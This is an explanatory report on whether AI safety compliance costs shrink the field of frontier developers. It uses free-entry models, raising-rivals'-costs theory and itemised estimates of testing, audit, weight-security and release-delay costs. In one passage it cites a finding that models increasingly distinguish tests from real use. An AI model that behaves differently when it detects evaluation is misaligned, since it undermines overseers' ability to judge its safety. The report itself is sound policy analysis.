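# Safety compliance costs as a barrier to entry in AI development

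## What does it mean to say that safety rules work by shrinking the field?

Safety compliance costs are the money and time an AI developer spends obeying safety law by running required tests, paying outside inspectors, and guarding its systems against theft. These costs are a barrier to entry when they make a market harder to enter than it was for the companies already there. Supporters of binding safety rules hope the rules will calm a race in which AI companies skip precautions to get ahead of one another. But if only a few companies can afford to comply, the race may calm down mainly because fewer companies are in it, leaving those few with a market that newcomers can hardly enter.

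Suppose five companies build competing AI models. Each thinks a new model needs ten weeks of safety testing but stops after four, because a rival might release first. A law then requires eight weeks. Two companies cannot pay for that and close. The remaining three test for nine weeks. Each remaining company used to skip six weeks of testing and now skips one, so racing, measured by skipped weeks, has fallen by five weeks per company. How much of that fall came from the testing rule, and how much from the two closures?

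The before-and-after numbers are not enough to determine how much of the increase in testing, from four weeks to nine, came from the law itself and how much from the closures. That depends on how long all five companies would have tested under the law if they had stayed in business. Suppose they would have tested for the required eight weeks. Then the law alone accounts for four of the five added weeks, and the closures account for the fifth. Now suppose the law requires only five weeks but the outcome is the same, with two companies closing and the other three testing for nine weeks. If all five had stayed and tested for the required five weeks, the law would have added only one week, so the closures account for the other four.

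A *safety floor* is a minimum level of testing, security or other precaution that the law requires of every covered developer. *Racing* means that developers cut precautions or release early because they fear a rival will get ahead. A company that releases early because it finished its tests early is not racing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Han and colleagues, in a model that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, assume that taking precautions has some cost for a developer and that skipping them lets it move faster.

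The *direct effect* is the reduction in racing that comes from every developer having to meet the same floor. The *field-size effect* is the change in racing that comes from the floor altering how many developers remain. In symbols, let R(n, f) be the weeks of testing that each developer skips when n developers compete under a floor of f weeks. For the eight-week law:

- direct effect = R(5, 0) − R(5, 8) = 6 − 2 = 4 weeks
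- field-size effect = R(5, 8) − R(3, 8) = 2 − 1 = 1 week

The field-size effect can be negative if the survivors race harder than the original five would have under the same floor. It can also be zero. If nobody goes beyond the floor, each company will test for exactly eight weeks, whether there are three companies or thirty. The number of developers then matters only for precautions that the law doesn't require. There are probably many of these in AI. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer that has met its testing floor can still be careful or careless in many other ways.

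These numbers measure racing per developer. Having two fewer companies also removes two sources of models that could go wrong, even if the remaining companies behave just as before. That may well improve safety, but it does not show that any remaining company has become more careful.

The best policy depends on which effect is larger. If the direct effect is larger, a government can allow more competitors under a floor, and could pay new companies' testing bills, without giving up much safety. If the field-size effect is larger, the floor improves safety mainly through concentration, meaning that a few companies hold most of the market, and paying newcomers' testing bills would undo part of the gain.

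Existing work gives some support to each side. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes something close to a pure direct effect in the drug industry, where companies compete hard to be first but seldom race to the bottom on safety. It credits strict approval rules, liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines, which together raise the minimum acceptable standard for every company. The effect of the rules alone is hard to isolate from the other two causes, though, and because drug approval is expensive, having fewer competitors might have helped too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a study of the political economy of responsible AI, cites an argument by Engler that compliance costs can reinforce market concentration. This supports the claim that rules can shrink the field, but companies in a concentrated market do not necessarily race less.

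### What the rules would require

Proposals for AI safety floors combine five kinds of requirement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends a version of each to governments in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

- Capability testing obliges a developer to find out whether its model can do specified dangerous things. Anthropic's four categories are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
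- Outside audit obliges a developer to let an independent party check its models and its safety claims. Anthropic would give this evaluator the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and would have it publish its own review.
- Security of model weights obliges a developer to protect its models' trained parameters, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy, against outside thieves and disloyal staff.
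- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone seriously wrong, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control that injures someone. Anthropic suggests a deadline of 15 days.
- Approval before release forbids a developer to put a model on the market until a regulator has agreed.

Approval requirements burden developers more than audits do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment, with Anthropic's, in which the government can block or reverse one. An audit requires fees and staff time. A power to block adds delay and the risk of refusal after the developer has paid for training. If the delay applies equally to every developer, its direct effect is to give them all less reason to hurry. It can also shrink the field, because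 a company with little cash runs out of money sooner than a rich one.

Few of these requirements bind anyone in the United States so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, safety planning and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending federal proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal office limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Such a limit would constrain the pace of the race itself, whatever precautions developers took.

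Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though it lists SpaceX instead of xAI. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges do not amount to a safety floor, because they cover only the companies that signed, and a signatory that sees a rival pulling ahead can drop its pledge just when a floor would have to hold.

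### The field in December 2026

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, so the number of frontier developers depends on where the cutoff is set. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four more American companies, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build serious models. A looser count that includes them gives seven, which fits the estimate of five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) gave a year and a half ago in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

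China has many more companies with competitive models. Gul counts dozens, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. New companies are still entering the market. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private. Chinese developers are strong in *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available private-weight model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude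 model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The secret tests may be the better guide, since a developer can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the Chinese developers' possible lag at up to nine months and cites American export controls on chips as one cause.

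A company a few months behind the leader still counts as part of the field in a race. Companies race because they fear rivals, and they have reason to fear a follower that could catch up within one release cycle.

Below the frontier companies are many smaller model makers, which train modest models or adapt open-weight ones for a particular use. A rule can easily remove one group and leave the other untouched. Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim the law at large developers, and Anthropic's framework also covers only very large ones, so neither could drive out a small maker directly. The White House's plan for voluntary vetting would instead exempt cheaper open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A floor that covered every model maker might close hundreds of small firms while the frontier companies paid the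 compliance costs and kept racing as before. The market would then be more concentrated, with no gain from the field-size effect.

A strict security rule would forbid open-weight developers' way of doing business, however much money they had, because no developer can guard weights that it gives away. Cost is therefore not their main problem.

### What the claim needs

Safety rules work by shrinking the field only if three conditions all hold. If any of them fails, the rules may still reduce racing, but only through their direct effect.

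The floor's compliance costs shrink the field only if they are large enough to make some companies leave or keep newcomers out. A *viable developer* is a company that can expect to cover its costs, including compliance, and so enters or stays. Opponents of regulation often argue that a startup living on venture funding must choose between complying and surviving, a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes in order to dispute. That may be true of a startup, but it is less obvious for a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. Developers also fail or fall behind for reasons unrelated to safety law, such as chip shortages, and those departures should not be attributed to the floor. Rules can also create obstacles other than cost. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the federal government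 finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favors established companies because open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

The companies that exit must also be ones that frontier developers fear as competitors, or those developers will have no reason to slow down. A safety floor could even force a careful developer with little money to close while a careless, wealthy one pays for its audits and carries on. Some rivals may be beyond the law's reach. If an American floor drove out two American companies, the survivors would still be worried about Moonshot and DeepSeek.

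Finally, having fewer competitors must make those that remain race less. This is plausible because each company runs a smaller risk of being overtaken during an extra month of testing, and a small group can more easily watch one another and agree to wait. But two companies that are nearly level may each feel that they would lose everything by waiting a month. Under the invented law, the three remaining companies raced less. The real frontier is already down to about three companies, with a crowd of followers some months behind, and developers still face competitive pressure to trade safety for speed.

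## How does a fixed compliance cost change the number of firms?

A *fixed compliance cost* is a cost of obeying a rule that is the same whatever the company's size. A required $10 million test, for example, costs a developer the same amount whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Economists usually study the effect of such a cost with a free-entry model, in which companies keep entering a market until the next one would lose money. The standard version builds on Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which companies sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce.

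### The free-entry model

Let the price be A − BQ, where Q is the total output of all companies, A is the most that any buyer would pay, and B measures how fast the price falls as output grows. Each unit costs c to make. Each company's profit then follows in three steps.

1. A company that makes q units expands until one more unit adds nothing to its profit. The extra unit brings in a margin of A − BQ − c, but it also lowers the price of the q units that the company already sells by B each. The company therefore stops where A − BQ − c = Bq.
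2. If n companies are identical, they all choose the same q, so Q = nq. Solving for q gives q = (A − c) / (B(n + 1)).
3. The margin on each unit is Bq, so each company earns Bq², which equals (A − c)² / (B(n + 1)²).

The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* shorten this to S/(n + 1)², where S = (A − c)²/B measures the size of the market. S grows with the number of buyers and with what they will pay, but it is not the same as total sales. A company with no competitors would earn a quarter of S.

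*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) points out that a new company takes a share of the total profit and also shrinks that total by making competition fiercer. Profit per company therefore falls quickly as the number of companies, n, rises.

Now let F be the fixed cost of being in the market and K the fixed compliance cost. The market holds n companies if each of them can cover F + K and one more could not:

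S/(n + 1)² ≥ F + K > S/(n + 2)²

Suppose that S is $100 billion over one generation of AI models and that building a competitive model costs $3.5 billion. These figures are invented.

| Companies in the market | Each earns before fixed costs | Highest compliance cost that this many can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.0 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 2 | $11.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 3 | $6.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
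| 4 | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5 | $2.8 billion | none |

Without a rule, four companies survive and each keeps $500 million after its fixed cost. A fifth would earn only $2.8 billion, less than its fixed cost, so it stays out. A compliance cost of $100 million reduces what each of the four keeps to $400 million, but none of them leaves. Once the compliance cost passes $500 million, four companies can no longer all cover their costs, and one leaves. The other three then earn $6.25 billion each before fixed and compliance costs, and the compliance cost would have to pass $2.75 billion to remove another.

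If S and F are both a thousand times smaller, so that S is $100 million and a model costs $3.5 million, four companies still survive because the ratio of S to F is the same. But each keeps only $500,000, so a compliance cost of $1 million removes one of them. A cost of $100 million, which is a minor burden in the first market, removes all four here, since even a monopolist would earn just $25 million.

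The number of companies in a market is a poor guide to how much compliance cost they can bear. In the larger market, four companies survive at any fixed cost between about $2.8 billion and $4.0 billion. If the fixed cost were $3.95 billion, a compliance cost of $100 million would remove one. Markets with more companies tend to have less room to absorb added fixed costs. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* calculates that two companies can together keep up to 39% of what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs, while ten can keep at most about 5%.

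The economy as a whole can gain from having one company fewer. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show that too many companies tend to enter a market like this one, because part of a newcomer's profit is business taken from the others, while its fixed cost uses up real resources. In their linear example, seven companies enter where three would be best, and the government could improve the outcome by charging an entry fee. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend the result to some industries in which larger output lowers unit costs. In the $100 billion market, removing the fourth company costs buyers about $3.9 billion, but the remaining companies gain more than that, even after paying for compliance. The argument is weaker if companies offer different products, because buyers then also lose variety. Mankiw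 and Whinston find that this loss can reverse the conclusion.

### What the model leaves out

Real companies have unequal unit costs, and those with higher costs have much less profit to cover a fixed compliance cost than the average suggests. Suppose two companies sell a product for which nobody would pay more than $100. If both have a unit cost of $10, they earn the same profit. If one has a unit cost of zero and the other $20, the average cost is unchanged, but *Static Models of Oligopoly* gives a formula by which the weaker company earns a quarter of the stronger one's profit, and less than half of what it earned when their costs were equal. A fixed cost that two equal companies could easily bear may therefore drive the weaker one out of the market.

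The model also assumes that companies know their costs and revenues before they enter, but a developer often has to commit money before the regulator has finished writing the rule. Suppose a would-be fourth company thinks compliance is equally likely to cost nothing or $1.2 billion. The expected cost is $600 million, more than the $500 million it could afford, so it stays out, even though compliance may turn out to cost nothing.

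In the model, any company that can expect to cover its costs can raise the money it needs. In practice, a developer must pay for testing before it earns revenue, and lenders cannot easily tell a good startup from a bad one. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, cite work by Fudenberg and Tirole on companies whose rivals cut prices to drive them out. Such companies may be unable to borrow enough to survive, even if the capital market works well, because lenders lack information. The same could happen to a developer facing compliance costs, so a cost of $100 million might remove a company that is viable in the model.

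Sunk costs, which a company cannot recover by leaving, can keep existing companies in the market. Once the fourth company has spent its $3.5 billion on a model, it is better off staying open as long as the compliance cost is less than its $4.0 billion of earnings. A rule introduced at that point keeps out newcomers first and removes existing companies only later, when they have to decide whether to pay for another model. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This suggests that companies stayed because they had already paid. Sunk costs probably protect AI developers less than they protect chemical makers, because a model loses its value much faster than a chemical plant.

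### Costs that grow with output and costs that recur

Some compliance costs grow with sales, such as the cost of a rule that a developer must monitor every conversation with its model for signs of misuse. Companies can pass much of such a cost on to buyers. In the same $100 billion market, if A − c is $100, a compliance cost of $5 per unit raises the price by $4. Each of the four companies pays about $950 million in compliance but loses only $390 million of profit, and all four survive. A fixed cost of $950 million would have forced one of them out, because a fixed cost does not change how much each company wants to produce, so the price stays the same until a company exits.

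A cost that grows with output also removes fewer companies from small markets than a fixed cost does. The same $5 per unit would leave four companies in the $100 million market too.

The number of firms also depends on how often each must pay the cost. Suppose a secure computing facility costs $600 million and lasts for five generations of models. Ignoring interest, that is $120 million per generation, which all four companies in the larger market can afford. If the law instead required $600 million of testing for every generation, one of the four would have to leave.

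A one-off cost puts newcomers at a disadvantage in a way that a recurring cost does not. An *incumbent*, a company already in the market when a rule is introduced, may own a suitable facility, while a newcomer has to build one before it has sold anything. A charge for each new model affects both equally. It also gives them a reason to release fewer models, and some companies might stay in business by doing so.

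### How a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs

In the $100 billion market, a compliance cost of just over $500 million drives out one of the four companies and raises the profit of each remaining company from $500 million to about $2.25 billion. Each of the three now earns $6.25 billion and pays about $4.0 billion in fixed and compliance costs.

Oliver Williamson gave an early account of this kind of gain in 1968, in an analysis of the *Pennington* case. A large American coal producer had allegedly induced the miners' union to drive up wages, including those it paid its own miners. As Salop and Scheffman (1983) summarize Williamson's explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the large companies used more machinery and the small ones more labor, so an industry-wide wage contract raised the small companies' costs more. Suppose that a wage rise adds $1 to the cost of a ton of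 coal at a mechanized mine and $3 at a small one. If the small mines cut production and the price rises by $2, the mechanized mine makes $1 more on every ton. A later game-theoretic paper, *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry*, shows that higher wages can deter entry even if newcomers use the same technology as the incumbent.

Salop and Scheffman turned the idea into a general model with one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. Raising everyone's costs increases the dominant company's profit if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. They argue that this is an easier way to hurt competitors than selling below cost, which loses money at once in the hope of later profits. Raising costs can be profitable immediately, even if no competitor leaves, and it does not require large cash reserves. One of their examples is a mandatory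 product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Today people would call this a *regulatory moat*, meaning protection from competition that a company gains because its rivals find a rule harder to meet.

However, Salop and Scheffman (1986) find that the small companies' profits can also rise if the price goes up enough, in which case the strategy looks more like collusion than an attack.

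Hviid and Olczak extend the argument to fixed costs and reach a stronger result. A company can gain even if the rule costs it as much as it costs its rivals, or somewhat more, as long as a rival leaves and the company stays. In the table above, the difference in earnings between three companies and four is $2.25 billion, while the difference between four and five is about $1.2 billion. Before the rule, each of four companies keeps at most about $1.2 billion, because otherwise a fifth would have entered. After a rule just strict enough to remove one of them, each survivor keeps $2.25 billion. A company that could set the compliance cost would raise it to just over $7.6 billion, which would leave it alone in the market with almost $14 billion.

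The company that gains can be the less efficient one. Hviid and Olczak's condition implies that, if demand is linear and falls to zero at a price of $100, a company with a unit cost of $14 could profitably drive out a rival with a unit cost of $6.

This gives incumbents a motive to ask for a rule only if it is expensive enough to remove a competitor or keep one out. If compliance costs $100 million, each of the four companies in the example just loses that amount. At $2.5 billion, three survive, but each is worse off than with no rule. If the companies are identical, none can be sure in advance that it will survive.

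### When a bigger market does not bring more companies

So far we have assumed that a model costs $3.5 billion. Under this assumption, new companies enter as the market grows, but their number grows more slowly than the market. If S rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the number of companies rises from four to nine.

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) considers industries in which companies choose how much to sink into quality, for instance through research or advertising. This spending is an *endogenous sunk cost* because it results from competition within the market. When the market grows, a better product wins more revenue, so each company has reason to outspend the others, and anyone who wants to compete has to match them. If spending per company also rises fourfold in the example, to $14 billion, the market still supports only four companies.

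There is good evidence for this outside AI. Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Ellickson studied supermarkets in 51 American markets and found that four to six companies made most of the sales, regardless of market size. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román 2010) compared several kinds of retailing in Chile. Larger markets were less concentrated where such spending was less likely to matter, but concentration among supermarkets did not change with market size.

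Frontier AI may well fit the same pattern, since developers compete largely by spending more on training. If so, regulation isn't needed to explain why there are so few frontier developers, and market growth won't necessarily replace companies driven out by minimum safety requirements. Cutting compliance costs might not bring many companies back either, because a newcomer would still have to match the leaders' training budgets.

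### When a minimum standard helps a market

A safety floor can also make a market work better, and may keep some companies in it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail if buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half of all models are reliable, cost $70 to supply and are worth $100 to a buyer. The other half are unreliable, cost $10 to supply and are worth $20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60. Suppliers of reliable models then lose money and leave, so only unreliable models remain.

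Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) examines minimum standards as a remedy. If the law bars the unreliable models in this example, the companies selling them leave the market, but buyers will pay up to $100, so the reliable suppliers can return.

Leland's result assumes that buyers cannot judge quality and that better products cost more to supply. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger reversed the second assumption, so that the best suppliers gave up the least by supplying. The market could still fail, but it no longer followed that quality would generally be too low or that licensing would always be desirable. Even where a standard helps, a certificate that buyers can choose to ignore may work better, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarizes Leland's model. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set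 it too high.

A further condition is that the standard actually raises quality. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models an AI vendor that may meet the visible requirement and do little else. In its worked example, a vendor leaves a 37% chance of harm when its customers cannot easily switch and no independent auditor checks it, although removing the risk entirely would be best for society. A standard met in this way adds a compliance cost without giving buyers a reason to pay more.

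Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, also reached a favorable result, using a model in which two companies first choose their quality, which determines their fixed costs, and then compete on price. Without regulation, one makes a good product and the other a mediocre one, because similar products would lead to a price war. A minimum standard forces the worse company to improve. The better company already meets the standard, but it improves too, to restore the gap in quality. It can restore only part of the gap, so prices fall relative to quality and every buyer is better off.

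If quality here meant safety, a floor could lead a careful developer to take more precautions than the law requires, without anyone leaving the market. That would add to the floor's direct effect. But buyers would have to see the difference in safety and pay for it, and Leland assumes the opposite. Buyers may well pay for a model that does not leak their data, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

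Ronnen's result also depends on how companies compete. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), companies compete on quantity instead of price, and even a mild standard reduces total welfare. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, reports that in Scarpa's 1998 model, where three companies compete on price, the highest-quality company lowers its quality in response to a standard. In Pezzino's own model, three companies compete on quantity. The highest-quality company raises its quality slightly, the middle one lowers its quality slightly, and all three lose profit. Total welfare falls if all three are domestic but can rise if one is foreign.

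## How much do AI safety rules cost beside the cost of building a frontier model?

Published estimates for testing, audits and paperwork range from about $0.2 million to $1.5 million per model. Costs that size would not drive any company out of the hypothetical $100 billion market, where each of the four companies had $500 million to spare and one left once compliance cost more than that. Protecting a model's weights and waiting for permission to release it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but far fewer people have tried to estimate these costs.

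### Staff, tests and audits

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an itemized estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The group, which argued for binding rules, used the draft of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament had backed in June 2023 because it was the strictest version under negotiation. The estimate covers only work that developers were not already doing.

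The estimate varies with the amount of computing used in training, which is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

| Cost per model | Model of 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4 | Model of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the developer's own staff | €0.36 million | €0.51 million | €0.64 million |
| Testing by outsiders | €0.10 million | €0.16 million | €0.41 million |
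| Documents and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total | €0.82 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment needed to build the model | €61 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the developer's own testing takes five people three months. Three are operations and legal staff earning €200,000 a year each, and two are specialists earning about €425,000 each, the highest advertised salary The Future Society could find for such work. The Future Society assumed that testing takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing. Outside testing had no market price because academics and nonprofits did most of it, so The Future Society asked experts and looked at what comparable regulated industries pay. It also allowed for a second evaluation in case a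 model fails its first.

These figures are probably too low for the rules that people now propose. The internal testing cost covers salaries but not the computing needed to run the tests. An outside evaluator with the full access that Anthropic recommends would also need more than €410,000. Ten auditors paid €425,000 each would cost over €4 million a year. But even if the total for the largest model were ten times higher, it would be only 0.7% of the investment.

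*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) gives a lower figure. Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, estimates that a high-quality set of tests before release costs around $235,000, but does not explain what that amount covers. It is 0.3% of GPT-4's $78 million training cost and 0.12% of the $191 million for Google's Gemini. Wilson also cites a forecast that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027, which is probably closer than either of those figures to what a frontier model costs in 2026. The same tests would be 0.02% of $1 billion, and tests a hundred times as expensive would be 2.4%.

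The two estimates use very different costs for GPT-4. The Future Society counts the purchase of chips and other hardware plus a year of labor, while Wilson's training costs leave out staff. Dividing The Future Society's €1.03 million compliance cost by Wilson's $78 million training cost puts compliance at more than 1% of training cost, at least four times Wilson's share.

Wilson concludes that testing is too cheap to make the market more concentrated. Testing's small share of training cost doesn't quite prove this. In the free-entry model, a company's survival depends on what it has left after paying for its AI system, and a company that only just breaks even cannot afford another 0.3% of training cost. But a developer that spends $1 billion on a system can hardly predict its revenue to within a few million dollars, so a testing bill of that size is unlikely to decide whether it enters the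 market.

### Where 17 percent and €400,000 come from

People arguing about the AI Act often cite two much higher figures: an overhead of about 17%, and a cost of up to €400,000 for a small company. Both are based on numbers from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission.

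They imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and that the law treats as high-risk. Software that grades students would be an example. Each year, its maker would pay for:

- 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, or €10,977
- a fifth of an employee's time, or €12,800
- security testing, at €5,000
- additional data, at €500

The sum is €29,277, which is 17.22% of €170,000.

Nothing on this list grows in proportion to the cost of the system. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model would need more than 343 hours of compliance work, but not six thousand times more. Applying the 17% anyway gives $170 million a year, over a hundred times the compliance cost The Future Society estimated for a model that costs about €2 billion to build.

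Renda and colleagues also made two corrections that later accounts left out. They lowered their cost estimate for 2025 by about 36%, because companies already do some of the work and would get better at the rest, and they assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The regulatory news service DataGuidance reported the result in a headline as 17% of "total AI investment costs". Mueller then gave a total for the whole economy in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, while working at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

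The €31 billion is 17.22% of €182 billion, the total EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 in the higher of the two forecasts that Renda and colleagues used. Mueller therefore seems to have applied the full rate to every AI system in Europe. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, reached the same conclusion in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). With both corrections restored, the total is about €2 billion.

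Mueller's €400,000 figure is for a company with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk product, and it equals about 40% of that company's profits. CEPS thinks Mueller added its estimates of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (the documented procedures a company uses to check its own work) and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. The €330,000 is the top of CEPS's range for setting up the system, which starts at €193,000, and later products can share the system.

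According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), European Commission staff said that including the cost of a quality management system would be misleading, because most companies making AI systems already have one. Mueller defended including it, and is probably right in the case of a startup that has never sold a regulated product.

Neither figure describes general-purpose models, because Renda and colleagues did not estimate costs for them. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) quotes both in an argument about AI systems that combine dozens of models and learn from enormous datasets. The paper says "up to 17%" and limits the €400,000 to some types of system, but a reader could easily take the numbers as a guide to frontier AI. The Future Society also used the €330,000 figure, arguing explicitly that general-purpose models are more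 complex but that the draft's paperwork duties for them were lighter. On that basis, an expense that would take more than a third of a small company's profits comes to 0.02% of the investment in the largest model it considered.

There seems to be no official estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's final duties for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The two state laws mostly require staff work, some of which many developers already do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing frontier risks in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. The laws probably add little to those companies' costs, but a newcomer has to write its first plan.

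### One budget at three sizes

Suppose a strict law costs every developer $50 million a year, enough to employ nearly 120 people at The Future Society's top salary. The table compares that with a cost of $1.5 million, which is close to The Future Society's highest total, and with a hypothetical cost of $200 million for a law that also requires very strong security.

| Annual research spending | $1.5 million bill | $50 million bill | $200 million bill |
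|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.5% | 50% | 200% |
| $1 billion | 0.15% | 5% | 20% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% |

For comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. This is only a rough standard, because labor costs are not the same as research spending. By that standard, $50 million is a light burden for the largest company but a heavy one for a company that spends $1 billion.

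A company with $100 million to spend would lose half of its research budget, and frontier AI laws may well apply to such companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. O'Keefe and Frazier note that this much computing cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and that the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling. Without an adjustment or an exemption, the law's definition will cover smaller and smaller companies.

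### Guarding the weights

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. O'Keefe and Frazier, who cite the report, mention hardware restrictions and protection for key personnel among the physical measures such security involves.

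The lower levels overlap with the security that any company with valuable software and many customers would buy anyway, so a law requiring them would add little cost. There is no good public estimate of what the upper levels cost. If level 5 needed 200 specialists at €425,000 each, salaries would come to €85 million a year, before the cost of guarded buildings or special hardware. The figure of 200 is a guess, but a defense against a major state's intelligence service could hardly cost much less, and a $200 million bill is plausible.

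Most of the cost of protecting a model's weights is fixed, because a thief needs only one copy, however many customers the company has. A small developer that rents computing power from a large cloud company could share that company's guards and locked rooms, if the law accepted that arrangement. It would still have to screen its own staff and limit who can access the weights.

Strict security also slows research, because people who cannot copy a model freely take longer to run experiments on it. If security slowed a $1-billion-a-year research program by 5%, the company would lose $50 million worth of work each year. Unlike the guards' wages, this loss grows with the size of the program.

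### The price of waiting

If a company has annual revenue of $65 billion and a new model would add a tenth to that, or $6.5 billion a year, a 30-day delay costs the company 30/365 of the increase, or about $0.5 billion. That is more than 2,000 times Wilson's figure for the cost of testing.

The loss of profit is smaller, since the company also saves the cost of running the model for those 30 days, and some customers will buy a month later. But a company that releases four such models a year takes that loss four times. It also loses more if a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait takes its customers in the meantime.

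The same calculation casts doubt on estimates that count only salaries. The Future Society assumes that staff test the largest model for more than five months, which costs €0.64 million in wages. If the company in this example delayed its model's release for that long, it would lose about $2.9 billion in sales. Developers can avoid most of this loss by testing early versions while they are still improving the model, so a testing rule may cost much more if it applies only to the finished version.

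The United States now has a voluntary review period for new frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public release usually comes after the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

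For the company earning $65 billion, a 14-day wait would cost about $0.25 billion and a 90-day wait about $1.6 billion. The difference is far larger than any published estimate of the cost of the tests, so it makes sense that companies argued about the number of days. These figures are upper limits, because the review might not delay the release at all if government experts examine a model while the developer is still running its own tests.

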